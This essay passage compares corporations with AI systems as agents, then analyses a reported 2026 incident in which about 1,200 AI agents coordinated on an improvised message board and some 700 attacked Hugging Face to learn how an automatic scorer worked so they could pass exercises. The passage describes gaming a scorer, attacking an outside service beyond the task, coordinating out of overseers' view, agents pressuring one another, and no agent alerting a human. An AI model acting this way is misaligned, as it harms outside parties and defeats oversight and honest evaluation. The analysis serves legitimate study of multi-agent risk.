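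Stross also reasons in the opposite direction, with companies as the source of the analogy and future AI programs as the target. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he wants economists and technologists to use the growth and consequences of companies as a template for thinking about AI. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, calls the comparison a provocative analogy.

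Boing Boing also reports the suggestion that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting fears about their own businesses onto computers. This might explain their fear, but the fear could still be justified.

### Yudkowsky's reply about abilities

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares companies with superintelligences, which are hypothetical AI programs far more capable than any person at almost every mental task. He accepts that companies have many human abilities, such as making plans and deceiving people, because they consist of humans. But he thinks they greatly outperform individuals only at work that many people can do at the same time.

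Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because different teams can work on the wings and the cockpit. A game of Go doesn't divide this way, so a huge company in 2010 could have done little better than let its strongest player choose the moves. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet.

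Yudkowsky also points out that companies make mistakes that outsiders can predict. A superintelligence would plan so well that no person could reliably improve on its choices.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) distinguish a superintelligence from a company by definition, since a superintelligence must be more capable than a large organisation of people. They also estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, with factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from more efficient programs. If a company of 100 people grew tenfold every year, after eight years it would need more employees than there are people on Earth. They stress that the trend in computing power may not last, but we could not have predicted it from the history of companies.

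These replies defeat the reassuring argument that people can live with superintelligent programs because they have lived with companies for centuries. They are less effective against Stross's warning that if people struggle to control slow systems made of humans, they may struggle even more with fast ones made of software. But that warning depends on companies and programs being hard to control for a shared reason. Governments find companies hard to control partly because companies employ voters and pay taxes, which may not be true of programs.

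### List's comparison of group agents with AI systems

Christian List makes a more limited comparison. As *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* explains, he defines an agent as something with states that represent how the world is, states that represent how it would like the world to be, and an ability to act on both. He thinks such a system can run on biological, social or electronic "hardware". Sales figures, targets and staff can play these three roles in a company, as stored information, an objective and software tools can in an AI program.

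In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argued that companies and AI systems raise similar moral and legal problems because both are non-human agents that affect society. In particular, either may cause harm for which no individual is fully to blame. He suggested that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or somebody has accepted liability in advance.

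The table below compares a large company with the kind of AI that worries people, a highly capable program that pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

| Feature | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | loose match | Law and contracts set a company's boundary, while engineers decide which machines and accounts a program may use |
| Goals of its own | loose match | Both can pursue a target in ways nobody wanted, but a company does so through people who have other goals as well |
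| Choice | close match, on List's definition | Both act on information about the world and a target, and the three parts of the definition correspond one to one |
| Consistent beliefs and preferences | unknown | A company may contradict itself because its members disagree, but nobody knows how consistent such a program would be |
| Learning and intelligence | no match | A company can think only as fast and as well as its people and their tools allow |
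| Awareness and responsibility | awareness unknown, responsibility a loose match | Nobody can measure awareness in either. A company can answer for its conduct through its board, while a program may need someone to answer for it |

The comparison supports some conclusions about responsibility. Wells Fargo dismissed staff over the unauthorised accounts, but this left in place the sales targets behind them. An AI program that pursues a badly chosen target raises the same problem, so investigators should examine the target as well as looking for a person who made a mistake. This conclusion holds because both systems do what raises their score, including things that the people who chose the score did not intend.

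It also supports List's suggestion about liability. Courts can already penalise a company without deciding whether it feels anything, but the penalties depend on the people in it. A fine works because shareholders and managers dislike losing money. We have no reason to expect a program to mind a fine, so it makes more sense to fine whoever accepted liability for it, who can then change the program or switch it off.

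We can't use the comparison to predict how quickly AI programs will improve, what they will be able to do or whether governments will have time to respond. Those predictions depend on learning and intelligence, the row where companies and AI programs don't match. The comparison also doesn't show that AI programs will seek profit, since companies do so partly because bankruptcy removes those that don't.

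Companies are therefore artificial agents in a modest sense, and useful examples of how a badly chosen target can cause harm, but they are poor evidence about superintelligence. This verdict would change if a company's ordinary staff, working without AI programs, regularly beat the world's best individuals at tasks that can't be split up, such as a game of chess. That would mean organising people can produce the kind of ability that Yudkowsky says companies lack.

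### Predictions of group agents made of AI programs

Genewein and colleagues name large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from AI as capable as a person to superintelligence. The other three are larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself. This is a prediction about what a collective could do, and it could come true without the collective becoming an agent, just as a stock market combines more information than any one trader has but has no goals.

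Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that anyone trying to make AI follow human intentions can no longer consider each agent in isolation, because interacting agents may develop their own rules and authorities. He thinks AI agents might one day even make an explicit pact. His main evidence is the incident of July 2026.

That month, the AI company OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on computer security exercises, and meant each to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the same experimental model.

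Many of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot. The right response depends partly on whether the group of programs was itself an agent. An agent might have replaced lost members and carried on, whereas cutting off the news might have been enough to stop many similar programs that were only responding to the same news.

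The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, which mentions hopes, duties and promises. Grinbaum treats it as a record of the reasons the agents gave, without assuming that it reveals what caused their behaviour. Saying that an agent "wanted" or "believed" something is therefore an as-if claim.

### Who belonged, and why about 500 did not join

Any agent that found the board could read it and post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off a response. Some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, which let others check that two messages came from the same sender. METR counted 19 agents that had posted keys by the end of that day, and 429 signed messages. The signatures could expose an impostor but didn't establish which agents were members.

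How many agents belonged to the group therefore depends on whether we count the 1,200 that used the board or the 700 that joined the attack. If we count all 1,200, about 500 members took no part in the attack, which might suggest that the group was deeply divided.

METR's other figures make this unlikely. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. At most 53 of them stayed out, so around 450 of the 500 must have been outside this group. Those 450 had probably stopped running before the attack, or arrived too late to play much part. METR describes only one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another limited what it would do but carried on.

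The 500 are thus mostly evidence of high turnover and little evidence of dissent. But near-unanimity among those present doesn't show that they formed one agent either. Because most of them ran on the same model, they might have made the same choice separately, as copies of a chess program choose the same move. Researchers could test this by giving isolated copies the same news about Hugging Face without mentioning other agents. If nine out of ten still joined, the board would have mattered mainly as a source of news.

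### Whether the agents shared a goal

METR had AI programs label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the agent's own exercise, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
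| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost all of the agents wanted the same information, but most could have used it for their own exercises. They would have had good reason to work together until one of them found it, even if none cared about the others. The table is also evidence against the idea that a few leaders controlled everyone, since only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment.

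These figures are rough. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, and warns that the AI programs it used for the analysis may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

Conflicts of interest are a better test of unity of purpose, and some agents faced one when they ran experiments that could end their own attempt at an exercise but would give the others information about the scorer. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure. One agent promised to take part, tried to delay, and apparently agreed after another reminded it of its promise.

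This is weaker evidence of a common goal than it looks, because many volunteers believed they had little to lose. They had already seen the answer to their exercise in a way they expected the scorer to penalise. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one type of experiment also cancelled its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its exercise greater than the likely benefit. The agents sometimes made sacrifices for the group, but their own prospects still affected what they were willing to do.

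### How the group made decisions and kept its work going

The agents developed conventions for sharing work. In messages, they could name the owner of a task, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. In one case the owner of a shared file disappeared, along with the file. Another agent had a spare copy but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could write there. This agent looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

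The conventions also failed. One agent allowed others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Another complained that somebody had changed shared files after it had asked everyone to wait.

Such rules could settle who did a particular job, but METR doesn't describe any procedure for choosing the group's overall direction. The move towards Hugging Face was more like recruitment in an insect colony. After one agent reported a breakthrough and another confirmed it, the share of agents on the board taking part rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%. Such a rise requires only that early choices attract others, as cockroaches gathering under a shelter show.

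The agents also did much of their work in the false belief that the scorer would read their records to check how they had found the answer. According to METR, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting an answer they had found on the first night. A single agent could make the same mistake, and because the agents had read the same paper about the exercises, their agreement doesn't show that the group had formed a belief of its own.

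The work did outlast individual agents. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that founded it passed its notes to a new agent with the same exercise and much more computing time left. While active, this successor issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that could be traced back to the successor. When the experiments on the scorer had nearly stopped, the successor also revived them by appointing one owner after another.

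Learning was less reliable, because agents had to notice what others had posted. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox to reduce clutter, but nobody used it. Another agent apparently reinvented the idea about five hours later, and this time it spread.

The most serious test of whether the group could survive losses came early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once. METR thinks something outside the group shut them down. By then all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped, and work on it fell sharply. A well-organised company might have appointed replacements. We can't tell whether the group depended on its coordinators, because it had also lost many ordinary members, and the others had less reason to continue an attack that had produced little useful information about the scorer. On 13 July some of the remaining agents organised other work under a new coordinator,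 so losing the old ones did not end all cooperation.

### Between a crowd and a company

The second table compares the group with one long-running AI agent.

| Feature | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | no match | Any agent that found the board could post, and no rule said who belonged |
| Goals of its own | loose match | Nearly all wanted the same information, but mostly for their own exercises |
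| Choice | loose match | The agents could assign and veto particular jobs but had no known procedure for setting the group's direction |
| Consistent beliefs and preferences | unknown | They shared a belief about the scorer, but similar programs might have reached it separately |
| Learning and intelligence | loose match | Later agents could build on earlier work, but only if they noticed it |
| Awareness and responsibility | awareness unknown, responsibility no match | Nobody can measure awareness in the group, and it had no procedure through which it could answer for what it did |

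Grinbaum, who calls the group "the Board", similarly concludes that its properties establish "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". He argues that it was more than a set of separate programs because nobody designed it, it survived changes of membership, its members had different roles, and they treated its rules as reasons to act. One agent wrote that it should obey the collective. But he denies that the group was a responsible person, because it had porous boundaries, no unified way of making decisions and no institution through which anyone could hold it to account.

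This seems right, although the reasons Grinbaum gives are only weak support for calling the group an agent. He compares its independence with that of queues and markets, which also constrain the people who create them. A queue can last all day while everyone in it changes, and people obey its rules, but it has no goals. The stronger evidence is that agents passed projects on and sometimes accepted losses for one another. Grinbaum acknowledges that we don't know how typical the quoted exchanges are.

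He shows that reporters turned the group into a character within days, writing about a "swarm", a "hive mind" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". He expects people eventually to give the story a founding scene, which he calls a Hermon moment, after the mountain where fallen angels swear an oath together in an ancient Jewish text. The first message on the main board, an obvious candidate, was only a request for help with an exercise, and agents had already started another board about five hours earlier.

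Describing the agents as a rogue collective can also distract from the people who designed, ran and supervised them. OpenAI has managers and procedures, so it can explain and change its decisions, whereas the agents could do neither as a group. Companies also sometimes have staff who report wrongdoing to outsiders, a safeguard the group lacked. In about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

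A group decision that went against members' interests would be the evidence most likely to strengthen the case for corporate agency. Suppose the records showed that two large projects had competed for help, the agents had chosen between them by an agreed procedure, and agents on the losing side had then switched even though their own project still gave them a good chance of passing. Similar programs that each pursued their own exercise would have had no reason to switch.
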